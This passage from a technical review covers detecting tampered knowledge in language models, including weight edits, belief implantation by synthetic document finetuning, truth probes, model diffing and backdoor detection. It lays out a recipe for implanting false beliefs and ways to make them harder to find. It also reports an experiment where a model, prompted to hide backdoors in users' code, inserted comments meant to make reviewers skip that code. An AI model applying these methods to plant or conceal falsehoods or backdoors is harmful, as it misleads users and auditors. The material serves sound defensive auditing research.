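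The benchmark also supports the claim behind PoisonGPT that general tests miss edits. After ROME edits that injected misinformation, Llama 3's score on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 62.2 to 61.1, and its results on three other general benchmarks also changed little. Auditors therefore have more need of a specialised detector, but they can't tell from these tests which editing method to train it on.

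### Identifying the kind of edit

An auditor who correctly identifies a fact as edited may still not know whether the edit was an honest correction. To distinguish these cases, Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to sort answers into six classes. The classes are four types of harmful edit (misinformation, offensive content, bias and misleading advice about how to behave), ordinary factual updates, and unedited knowledge. They used four models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and three editing methods, one of which finetunes a single MLP layer.

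The classifiers' average F1 was 0.745 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above guessing among six classes. But they probably weren't mainly recognising edits. A classifier given only the text of the question and answer averaged about 0.78, compared with 0.82 for the best classifier of hidden states. One of the editing methods, UnKE, almost never worked on GPT-2 XL, which gave the intended answer in 1.4 percent of cases both before and after editing. A classifier of hidden states still scored 0.809 there.

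Li and colleagues infer that even failed edits leave traces. A simpler explanation is that the classifier sorts questions by topic, since a question about tax fraud already suggests what kind of harmful answer someone might have inserted. Unedited knowledge was the hardest class to identify. The best text-based classifier, which also used output probabilities, put about 31 of the roughly 80 unedited test items in one of the edited classes. Performance dropped sharply on models that nobody had edited, and errors were common. This is the most serious failure for an audit, because most models an auditor examines may be clean.

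The study also measured transfer between editing methods. On Llama 2, a classifier of hidden states trained on finetuning edits scored 0.165 on edits made with GRACE, a method that stores its corrections in an added module. A classifier trained on GRACE edits scored 0.719 on finetuning edits. Transfer therefore sometimes works, but an auditor who doesn't know which method was used can't tell in advance whether it will.

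### One edited fact among ten thousand

The DEED study's tests used equal numbers of edited and unedited facts in every setting, as its appendix confirms. The best result, for ROME on GPT-J with zsRE, came from 1,626 facts, of which 813 were edited. In a real audit, edited facts would probably be very rare, so a flagged fact would be less likely to be edited than in these tests. The paper does not calculate this effect, but it can be worked out from the reported precision and recall.

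With equal numbers in the two groups, the false-alarm rate is

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The best result had a precision of 98.6 percent and a recall of 97.4 percent. Its false alarm rate was therefore 0.974 × 0.014 / 0.986, or about 1.4 percent, which is 11 false alarms among 813 unedited facts.

Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 facts, one of which someone has edited. The detector will very probably flag the edited fact, but it will also flag about 138 of the others, so fewer than 1 flag in 100 will be correct. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of edited facts. It also includes the detector trained on GPT-J and applied to its instruction-tuned relative. In that test, precision was 87.1 percent and recall was 95.5 percent. If that test was also balanced, the false-alarm rate was about 14 percent, ten times as high, although F1 was only 7 points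 lower.

| Share of facts edited | Correct flags, same model | Correct flags, instruction-tuned relative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.6% | 87.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 42% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.07% |

Nobody knows how common edited facts are, so 1 in 10,000 is only an illustration. Even at that rate, the detector could save work by cutting a list of 10,000 facts to about 140, which a person could investigate by other means, and it would rarely lose the edited one. The auditor could also raise the detector's threshold for a flag, though it would then miss more edits. Checking only a short list of facts that the auditor already has good reason to suspect helps most, because a flagged fact is far more likely to be edited when 1 fact in 100 is edited than when 1 in 10,000 is. Even with these remedies, a single flag in a broad scan is not good evidence of tampering.

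### Asking again with a different prompt

As a second test, for the facts that remain, an auditor might try to recover the old answer, which edits often suppress without erasing. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) do this without changing the model's weights. Their method, MEMENTO, learns 16 artificial token vectors that are placed before the question to steer an edited model towards its earlier answer. Training requires 1,000 known edits and the original model's output.

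Across three models and five editing methods, the prefix restored the original model's top answer for 80 percent of the edited facts it had not been trained on. It worked for 80 to 85 percent of AlphaEdit edits, which are barely visible in the largest components of a weight matrix. A prefix trained on edits from one method also worked well on edits from others, a clear advantage over the detectors. A version made of ordinary text tokens, which an auditor could type into a public interface, restored the original answer for 49 percent.

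The prefix also changes the answers of models that nobody has edited, so a changed answer is weak evidence of an edit. On a clean Llama 3, a prefix learned from MEMIT edits raised the share of correct answers from 52.8 to 77.3 percent, so it must have changed at least 24 percent of all answers. A detector that flagged every fact whose answer changed would have a far higher false-alarm rate than the best DEED classifier. The prefix is more useful once an auditor has other reasons to suspect a fact, since the new answer may be the one the model gave before the edit.

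### What the internal states add

In the DEED study, Youssef and colleagues also trained a separate, simpler classifier on the hidden states of each layer to test whether detection depends on the layer used. When ROME had edited layer 19 of GPT-2 XL, classifiers on earlier layers could not separate edited from unedited facts. Performance rose from layer 19 onwards and was best between layers 23 and 47.

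The architecture guarantees the first part of this result, because a change to layer 19 cannot affect what the model computes in earlier layers. An auditor could still use the pattern to identify which layer someone edited. But the auditor needs a set of known edits to train the classifiers, so in this experiment they can identify the layer only once they can already detect edits.

Choosing a better layer brought a modest gain. On GPT-J with CounterFact, moving from the last layer to the one before it raised F1 from 85 to 90 for ROME edits and from 67 to 72 for MEMIT edits. An AdaBoost classifier using only output probabilities scored 89.2 and 75.6. Output probabilities also worked better than the final hidden state in 12 of the 16 combinations of method, model and dataset. The difference was largest for editors that do not try to locate facts. On zsRE, classifiers using hidden states identified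 MALMEN edits no better than chance, while those using only probabilities scored 74.0 on GPT-J and 68.0 on GPT-2 XL.

An auditor may need only the top ten of the 1,000 probabilities. With just those ten, F1 fell by less than 5 points, if at all, in 15 of the 16 combinations. Several commercial services disclose that many for each token, so this kind of check could work on some models whose weights the auditor can't see.

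## Beliefs implanted by training on documents

Youssef and colleagues excluded facts implanted by finetuning from their detection study, so their results do not cover an attacker who trains a model on false text instead of editing its weights directly. This attacker does not choose a layer or write a single answer into a matrix, and the training can produce something closer to a belief than an edited answer usually is. An auditor therefore has less reason to expect an outlying component or an overconfident answer, and has to look for differences in how the model represents the belief.

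### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, presented the method as a tool for safety research, for example to build test models or to overwrite dangerous knowledge with harmless errors. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined it and measured how deep the resulting beliefs go. One of their false claims is that Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022, when in fact they rejected the amendment. Implanting it takes five steps:

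1. Someone writes a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For Kansas it includes a 52 to 48 percent result, unexpectedly high rural turnout and the six-week abortion ban that followed.
2. A language model extracts the key facts, lists kinds of documents that might mention them (news articles, textbooks, academic papers) and works out ideas for particular documents.
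3. The language model writes the documents, then criticises and revises each one so that it agrees with the description. The usual number is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
4. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Both measures keep the finetuned model from bringing up Kansas in unrelated conversations.
5. The target model trains on the whole mixture by predicting the next token, as in its original training, except that it does not learn to predict the tag.

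Generating the documents for one claim costs about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model. The false belief typically emerges after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Training on many kinds of document, rather than on paraphrases of one text, made models much better at applying a claim to indirectly related questions. Famous names and institutions in the documents made no difference. A notice at the top of every document stating that its content was false weakened belief in only the most absurd claims.

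Document training, unlike a ROME edit, has no site chosen in advance. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA, a common finetuning technique that freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank change to each of many matrices. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, applied LoRA to the attention, MLP and output layers in the runs it describes in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026). In most of the runs by Slocum and colleagues, the change to each matrix had a rank of at most 64, and a rank of 1 was enough when training lasted ten times as long. Low-rank changes might show up in a singular value decomposition, as many ROME edits do, but that would depend on their size relative to the original matrices, which Slocum and colleagues did not examine.

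### Measuring the depth of a belief

Slocum and colleagues define "belief depth" as how closely an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from the original training. They measure it by whether the model applies the claim in related contexts, maintains it under scrutiny, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, and sorted them by how plausible the model would probably have found them beforehand. The knowledge cutoff in the table is the date when the model's original training data end.

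| Class | Claims | Example | Conflict with existing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | None |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts some training text, but is conceivable |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible until someone looks closely |
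| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic science or history |

To test generality, the researchers ask about the claim only indirectly. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F, they use separate tests to ask the model for smart oven code, safety rules in commercial bakeries, and a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. A second language model judges whether each answer fits the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discard ambiguous answers.

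Models trained on documents used most of the claims in all three kinds of task. One model had learned that financial traders are unconsciously drawn to prices that match Fibonacci ratios, an effect the documents credited to an invented researcher. When a user asked how to redesign a master's course in finance, the model recommended teaching this effect and cited the researcher by name. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, also made the original model apply most claims.

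Prompted and trained models differed when the researchers challenged the false claim. They told each model that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the claim, and had a second language model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while trained models mostly kept it, except for some egregious claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Longer reasoning made little difference. With up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-32B reversed its first conclusion in at most 10 percent of cases.

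Trained models gave up many false claims when a simulated web search returned the true account. But the original model accepted the false account about as readily when the search returned that instead. So an auditor who sees a model change its answer after reading a source learns little about where the first answer came from.

### Beliefs that hold in one context and fail in another

Wang and colleagues had already found that a model can act on a claim that it rejects elsewhere. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model then used this law to solve a physics problem, but it picked the true law when it had to choose between descriptions of the two.

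In a second case, closer to sabotage, Wang and colleagues taught a model the false claim that human reviewers always skip code below a comment telling them to ignore it. They also gave the model a system prompt telling it to hide backdoors in users' code. The model sometimes added such comments, although it almost never chose the false claim when it could compare it with the true one. An auditor who asks only for the model's considered judgement could therefore miss a false claim that still affects what the model does.

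*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) concludes from such problems that checking whether document training has implanted a belief takes essentially the same methods as checking for any belief in any model, and that a model may still be playing a role or responding to the context. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication of Wang and colleagues' experiments, also treats measurement as a central problem. Auditors therefore have no behavioural test of belief specific to implanted claims.

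### Why AlphaEdit did badly

AlphaEdit leaves the faintest trace in a model's weights of any locate-and-edit method, but Slocum and colleagues found that it performed poorly on almost every test of how deeply a belief was implanted. It often implanted one aspect of a claim without the rest. The edited model did not mention the invented Fibonacci effect when asked about the finance course, and it answered correctly that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment.

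The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the method and the claims. AlphaEdit changes the object linked to a subject, so they had to break each description into single sentences that each link one subject to one object. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment. When a longer sentence identifies it, the internal state that AlphaEdit reads at the end of the subject also carries information about the preceding words, and the edit attaches the new object to that mixture. More edits with different wordings did not reliably help.

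The comparison favors document training, because AlphaEdit was built for short facts, not narratives. It does not show that AlphaEdit fails to change a short answer, and changing a short answer is all some attackers need. But it agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that edited models often give the new answer and then judge the matching statement false. An attacker who wants a claim to influence advice, code and estimates has good reason to prefer documents. Looking for the marks that editing methods leave in the weights may not help auditors find a claim implanted this way.

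### Most implants read as true

A truth probe estimates from a model's internal state whether the model represents a statement as true. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 true and false statements about the categories of real companies, artists, plants and so on. The probe computes

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the vector at the statement's last token after layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B. Training sets the direction w and the constant b so that true statements get high values and false ones get low values.

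The researchers then turned multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims into pairs of statements. For gravity, one statement gives the inverse square law and the other the inverse cube law. They counted a pair as a success for the implant only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false. After document training, the success rate was high for most claims other than the most egregious. Wang and colleagues had found a similar result with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a probe trained on correct and incorrect Spanish translations.

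Prompted claims also passed this test at a high rate, even though prompted models often abandoned them under pressure. A standard truth probe therefore does not measure how deep a belief is. The probe also often favoured the false version of statements written as chat exchanges, even in the original model. The researchers suspect that it generalises less well to that format.

The larger difficulty for an auditor is that the probe usually agrees with what the model says. It classifies an implanted claim as true for the same reason that it classifies ordinary knowledge as true, and the auditor could learn as much by asking the model. The probe would add information if the model asserted a claim that its internal states represented as false. Guo and colleagues saw this kind of conflict after poorly targeted edits to a model's knowledge of which sports athletes play. After document training,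 the conflict is most likely with egregiously false claims, which an auditor can recognise without a probe.

Probes can also track how an implant affects neighbouring beliefs. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, implanting a false fact in a model with 3 billion parameters shifted related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. In Llama-3 8B, the control beliefs mostly stayed the same, but the false fact did not always spread to related beliefs. Unexplained errors around a topic might therefore be a sign of an implant in a small model, but a larger model with an implant might not show them.

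### A probe trained to catch implants

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which they call adversarial probing. Instead of training a probe to recognize truth from unrelated statements, as is standard, they trained it on examples of implanted falsehoods to find any direction that separates them from true statements.

They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more topics on which they had not trained it. They then trained a probe on layer 15 to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. The true implants served as a control. Without them, the probe could succeed by detecting that the model had recently been trained on thousands of generated documents about a topic, whether or not they were accurate.

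The probe caught most of the false claims, including the subtle ones that had passed the standard test. It missed three of the five events before the knowledge cutoff and all the events after it. When the researchers left out the true implants, the probe could also use traces of the training itself, and it caught more of the earlier events. It still mostly classified two of the earlier events and all the later ones as genuine.

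The claims that escape detection are the kind that a political saboteur would probably choose. False claims about events after the training cutoff are the hardest to detect because the model has no earlier account for them to conflict with. But if a model confidently describes events after the cutoff date its publisher states, an auditor can tell that someone trained it further, although the description may be accurate.

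Slocum and colleagues conclude that the most plausible implants are "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge, meaning that no single direction separates the two. The experiment shows only that a direction learned at one layer from 59 other topics did not carry over to these claims. Another layer or a more flexible classifier might do better. On the other hand, the researchers trained this model without mixing in ordinary web text, to save computing time. That may have made the implants more conspicuous than the full recipe would, in which case the probe's success on the other claims overstates how well it would detect implants made with that recipe.

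### Different does not mean disbelieved

A successful adversarial probe does not prove that the model disbelieves an implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues warn that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". A model could represent the claim differently from other claims because it learned it late, or from text with an unusual style, and still rely on it in every task.

To find out what their probe had picked up, the researchers compared its direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal states down into recognisable features. Some of the matching features respond to false statements or conspiracy theories, as expected of a truth probe. Others respond to hypothetical scenarios, such as a baseball pitched at 90 percent of the speed of light. A third group responds to text about what is normal, cautious or conventional,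 and these features push the probe towards classifying a statement as true.

That last group probably reflects how the documents were written. The generated text used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may separate implanted beliefs from real knowledge partly by the tone of the text each was learned from. Tone is weak evidence about what the model believes, and an attacker could remove the difference by writing documents that present the claim as routine.

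An auditor needs only a reliable sign that someone implanted a claim, not evidence that the model disbelieves it. The version of the probe without true implants better suits this purpose because it can use traces of the training. But such traces also occur in honestly made models. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it aligns its Claude models partly by finetuning them on synthetic documents that reflect the principles it wants them to follow. A detector of generated training text could flag those models too.

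Training the probe also requires knowing which claims were implanted and which of those are false. Slocum and colleagues knew this because they had implanted the claims themselves. An auditor of an unknown model would not, and one who did would have little left to discover. The auditor could instead implant practice claims in a copy of the suspect model and train the probe on those. At the prices in the study, documents for 40 practice claims would cost between $640 and $3,200, plus the cost of training. The result on held-out topics suggests that such a probe could detect less plausible claims implanted by the same recipe. Nobody has shown that it would detect claims implanted with someone else's documents, or claims that were already in the model before the practice training. The auditor would also still need a list of statements to run it on.

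### Asking for surprising beliefs

In this study, the most effective way to find an unknown implant was to ask the finetuned model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs. Slocum and colleagues found that models often named the implanted claim in reply. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals, a reference model or a list of suspect facts. The researchers think it works because the training documents so often describe the claim as surprising. They advise anyone building test models to remove such wording, and a careful attacker could also remove it.

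The researchers also told models that they had recently been finetuned on false information and asked what it might be. Models trained on the documents alone could sometimes name the topic. They named it about as often when the researchers described the information as true, so the answer does not show that the model recognised a falsehood. Training had made the topic so prominent that it came up whenever a question was open-ended enough to allow it. For instance, a model trained on a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention Relyvrio when asked about careers in health policy.

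Mixing in ordinary web text made models less able to name the implanted claim, and adding the tag to the start of every generated document almost removed that ability. The tag works because the model learns during training to produce text about the claim mainly when the tag is present. Users never type the tag, so the topic seldom comes up unprompted, but the model still gives the false answer when someone asks about it. Questioning over several turns recovered some of what a single question missed. In that test, a second language model without access to the claim helped the finetuned model work out what it might be.

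Even with both measures, the finetuned models mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model. An auditor can measure this excess only by comparing the finetuned model with a clean one, and that comparison can also reveal differences in internal activity. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), training on fewer documents or more unrelated text weakens those differences but also affects the implanted belief.

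Hiding an implant may make it less useful to the attacker. Apollo Research's models often recalled a claim when asked directly but ignored it while working on a task. Apollo therefore dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web text, so that the models would bring up the claim more readily. Slocum and colleagues found that including the tag and web text hardly reduced belief depth, so the effect may depend on the model and the task. It may not matter to an attacker who only wants a false answer to a direct question.

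Careless training can leave other clues. In Apollo's experience, 2 to 10 percent of responses from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, could end in random tokens or stray document text, while another model, Kimi K2.5, almost never did this. At one point, the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in Apollo's generated documents. A model that overuses an invented name or fails to stop cleanly may have been trained on such documents, but neither sign shows which false claim was implanted. Apollo found ways to reduce both problems.

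### Facts stored off the route of reasoning

When a model is trained on documents, nobody chooses where in the model the facts are stored, but they might still be stored in unusual places. The closest evidence comes from *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), in which Dai, Rao and colleagues finetuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts that the models did not already know. The models could recite nearly all of these facts but could rarely combine them.

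For example, a model might learn that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question asks which drug targets proteins expressed in the embryo, and never mentions IGFBP3. To see whether the model holds the missing information somewhere, the researchers use a technique they call self-patching:

1. They run the question through the model and save the internal state at the word "embryo" after one layer.
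2. They run the same question again and overwrite the state at that word in a different layer with the saved one.
3. They let the model finish and check whether it now gives the right answer.

The researchers repeated this for every pair of layers. As a control, they inserted states from an unrelated fact. Unlike causal tracing, self-patching also works on questions the model gets wrong. The table shows the biomedical results for three Qwen2.5 models.

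| Model size | Taught facts recalled | Two-step questions | With written reasoning | After an unrelated patch | After the best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| 3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| 7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

The best patch raised accuracy on two-step questions by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2 across six models and both subject areas. The researchers chose the best patch by checking results against the right answer, so these figures are an upper limit. The most useful states came from early or late layers and helped when moved into the middle layers. Dai and colleagues infer that finetuning stores new facts outside the middle layers, where the model does its multi-step reasoning.

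This pattern gives an auditor little to search for, though it looks like the kind of irregularity that supporters of localization hope to find. The scan needs a question about the right entity and an answer to check for, so the auditor must already suspect the fact. Early and late layers also make up much of the network. Useful information in early layers isn't unusual either, since Guo and colleagues found that the lookup of ordinary facts happens there too. The maps show newly taught facts, and an auditor can't tell how unusual the pattern is without knowing how often it appears for facts from the original training.

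It is also unclear whether the finding applies to synthetic documents. Dai and colleagues trained on short questions and answers, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents leads a model to use a claim in estimates and advice several steps removed from it. A belief used this widely may not be isolated. Apollo's models, which recalled claims but did not act on them, are more likely to hold isolated beliefs, but nobody has scanned them.

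An attacker could also reduce the misplacement. During finetuning, Dai and colleagues added a penalty that pulls an entity's middle-layer state towards its state in a later layer. This nearly doubled accuracy on two-step questions in two Qwen2.5 models and raised it by about 20 percent in two Llama models, without harming recall. An implant trained this way would also be harder to spot as an orphaned fact, which a model states but fails to reason with.

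## Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

An auditor who finds something odd inside a suspect model needs to know whether the model was always like that. The most direct way to find out is to compare it with a reference model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, describes the suspect's base model as "the one model an auditor always has". That is true if the publisher names the base model honestly and anyone can download it, as with GPT-J in the PoisonGPT case. If the suspect model's history is unknown, the auditor may have only a distantly related model for comparison, or none. It therefore matters how much these methods depend on the reference model for their success.

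### Subtracting internal states

Subtracting the original weights from the suspect's shows where training changed the model, but not necessarily what the model learned. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, point out that such differences are not generally interpretable. Many researchers therefore compare internal states. They run both models on the same text and subtract one state from the other at the same layer and token:

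δ = h(finetuned) − h(original)

Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this approach in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They used 33 models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty held one of five false accounts implanted by synthetic document finetuning, such as a false result for the Kansas abortion vote. Six had learned to give harmful advice, for example on investments, and six played a guessing game in which they hid a word. The last had learned to express a love of cats from training only on lists of numbers.

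The researchers ran each pair of models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the middle-layer difference at each of the first five tokens. They interpreted the averages in two ways:

1. They inserted the average difference into the model while it processed a simple pattern of repeated words, and recorded which words it predicted next. Depending on the model, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 words were relevant to the training topic at the most informative position.
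2. They steered the model by adding a scaled copy of the difference to its internal states while it answered 20 everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, one model trained on false baking advice began to write about a "Cake Baking Method".

To score the steering, the researchers converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured its average similarity to the training documents. They steered as strongly as they could while another language model still judged the text coherent. The steered answers closely resembled the training documents, far more than unsteered answers did.

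Minder and colleagues attribute to overfitting the fact that the opening words of an unrelated web page can reveal training on cakes. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its training error by representing cakes whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's state that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the original model's state. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the training documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant signal is overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than when they made the same replacement along unrelated directions.

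### An agent with and without the differences

The researchers also gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent could ask the models a limited number of questions, and another language model graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5.

| Information given to the agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
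|---|---|---|---|
| Internal differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Internal differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For the models with false facts, an agent could earn a grade of 2 by naming only the general topic, such as cake baking, without discovering that the model recommends 450°F. The topic still helps an auditor, because it can narrow the facts that a detector has to check to a few dozen claims.

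Every agent's questions went to both the original and the finetuned model, even when the agent wasn't shown the models' internal differences. The table therefore shows what those differences add for an auditor who already has the original model for comparison, but not what having the original model adds.

### What the reference adds

A later method gives a better idea of the reference's contribution because it also works without one. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, compared only the probabilities that the two models give to the next token. They let the finetuned model write text and scored each candidate token as follows:

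score = (1 + β) · log p(finetuned) − β · log p(original)

With β at 1, the researchers' usual setting, a token is favoured if the finetuned model gives it a much higher probability than the original does. A further rule excludes tokens to which the finetuned model gives a low probability. The researchers left out the usual chat format and started each text with nothing or with a single word such as "The" or "In". One language model summarised 50 of these texts, and another graded the summary from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the implanted account.

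This method averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20 false-fact models from the earlier study. The internal differences averaged 2.42 under the same grading and did worse on 19 of the 20. The new method was also about 170 times faster.

Setting β to 0 removes the reference, so the finetuned model writes freely. Gemma 3 1B still received an average grade of 3.71, so an auditor could have learned much of the implanted content from the suspect model alone. Qwen3 32B averaged only 1.82, compared with 4.36 when the researchers used the reference with settings better suited to that model. The reference therefore made a far bigger difference for the larger model, although two models are too few to establish a trend with size.

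In these results, an agent learned more from internal differences between the models than from ordinary questions, but it learned even more from a better way of comparing their outputs, which required no access to layers or weights. *Diff Mining* (2026), which also compares the two models' output scores, reports better detection of hidden objectives than an earlier method, including in harder settings where that method failed. An auditor with a clean model may therefore not need to locate a belief to find out what it is.

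### Older references and diluted training

The reference doesn't have to be the model that was finetuned to produce the suspect. Minder and colleagues repeated their test with five false facts in two small models, but compared each finetuned chat model with the base model that preceded chat training, so the difference also included all the ordinary chat training. The trace was weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

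Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace far more. The researchers kept the number of false documents at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 web texts. Adding 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 web texts, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with 80,000, steering revealed little more than ordinary answers did. The post *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* explains that when other text is present from the start, a strong constant signal is no longer the best way for the model to reduce its error.

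Dilution weakened the implant. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared with the first 4,000 texts, but the model also absorbed the false facts less well. Dilution weakened the implant much less in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. The loss may be even smaller for an attacker with a large model, since the web text in Slocum and colleagues' recipe hardly weakened the beliefs they implanted in Llama 3.3 70B.

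Activation differencing therefore scores high because the test models' training was unusually narrow, and an attacker has little reason to train a model that way. Minder and colleagues present the result partly as a warning that such test models are unrealistic. Brzozowski and colleagues tested their output comparison on the same undiluted models, so those scores don't show how well it would find a diluted implant.

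### A panel in place of the parent

When the parent is missing, an auditor can still ask how the suspect differs from other models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They audited Mistral and Qwen, each time using the other four models as the reference panel. The method has four steps:

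1. The panel models process the same web text, and the researchers train one shared dictionary of features on their internal states.
2. The suspect processes neutral text, and the researchers fit a linear map D that predicts its internal states from the panel's features z.
3. They subtract this prediction from the suspect's actual state. The remainder, h(suspect) − D·z, is what the panel cannot account for.
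4. They train a second dictionary on the remainder. They then rank its features by how much more active they are in transcripts of the behaviour under investigation than in control transcripts.

Wu and Che used small LoRA adapters to plant three objectives in both suspects: promoting an invented dessert brand, advocating the epicycles of Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion. The epicycles objective is the closest to an implanted false belief, but the adapter trained the model to advocate epicycles, which is not quite the same as believing in them.

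A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three on each suspect. The researchers also tried two alternatives on Mistral: a dictionary trained on the suspect alone, whose best relevant feature ranked 12th on average, and one trained on the suspect and Llama together, whose best relevant feature ranked 9th. Suppressing the top six features while the model wrote reduced the planted behaviour from 100 percent of answers to none, although it could also make the answers generic.

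However, the ranking needs transcripts in which the model already shows the planted objective. In the main test, the model showed it in every answer to the audit prompts, so a person reading those answers would have noticed it too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a panel can isolate the mechanism behind a known behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it can uncover an unknown behaviour. It also doesn't show how much an auditor loses without the parent model, because the two-model alternative compared the altered Mistral with Llama rather than with the original Mistral.

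The method assumes that whatever the panel models share is normal. If all four had learned the same falsehood from the same web pages, the shared features could account for it and the audit would miss it. The panel must also resemble the suspect closely enough for the unexplained remainder to be informative. It did not resemble Qwen, which had no planted objective, closely enough. When Wu and Che replaced Qwen's internal states with the panel's prediction, its next-token probabilities shifted about seven times as much as when Qwen was itself a panel member.

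The remainder for this Qwen model included features for emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing them reduced the share of answers on social issues that appealed to public order from 100 to 42 percent. The features therefore affected what the model wrote, but nobody had planted them for the experiment. Wu and Che note that the features might have counted as normal if the panel had included models with more similar training.

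### Building a stand-in for the parent

When the parent model is missing, auditors can also make a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model that they assume is clean and finetune it to reproduce the suspect's internal states on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. The copy learns how the suspect normally behaves but gets no information about behaviour that those prompts don't bring out. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and look for the groups on which the models still differ most.

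One suspect model had been trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger this behaviour, but the difference between the suspect and clean models on those prompts was still six standard deviations above the average for all groups of prompts. That would have given a good clue to an auditor who knew nothing about the trigger. In all eight models with backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored about seven or more standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The evidence for political censorship in two released Chinese models was weaker, at 5.0 and 0.9 standard deviations.

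None of the suspects had an implanted false fact. The method might work on one, because everyday prompts are rarely about a particular event, so the copy wouldn't learn the false answer from them. But the suspect's knowledge may also differ from the public model's on many obscure subjects, and each difference could look like an implant. The copy would also learn anything that affects the suspect on all text, including the constant topic signal that Minder and colleagues found. Haselhorst and colleagues say that behaviour without a narrow trigger is outside the method's scope.

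### Test scores as a substitute

An auditor without the original weights may still know the original model's published test scores. If the suspect model scores the same, it may still have been edited. Mao and colleagues found that malicious ROME edits barely change general benchmark scores, and a newer experiment shows that such a score can stay the same even after a thousand edits.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one after another, with a cautiously tuned LoRA adapter. The model's MMLU score was 0.6275 both before and after. Anand then tested it on 174 facts about subjects that the edits had not touched. For each fact, the model received a passage, and Anand compared the probability of a competing answer with that of the answer the model had originally remembered:

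M = log P(competing answer | question, passage) − log P(remembered answer | question, passage)

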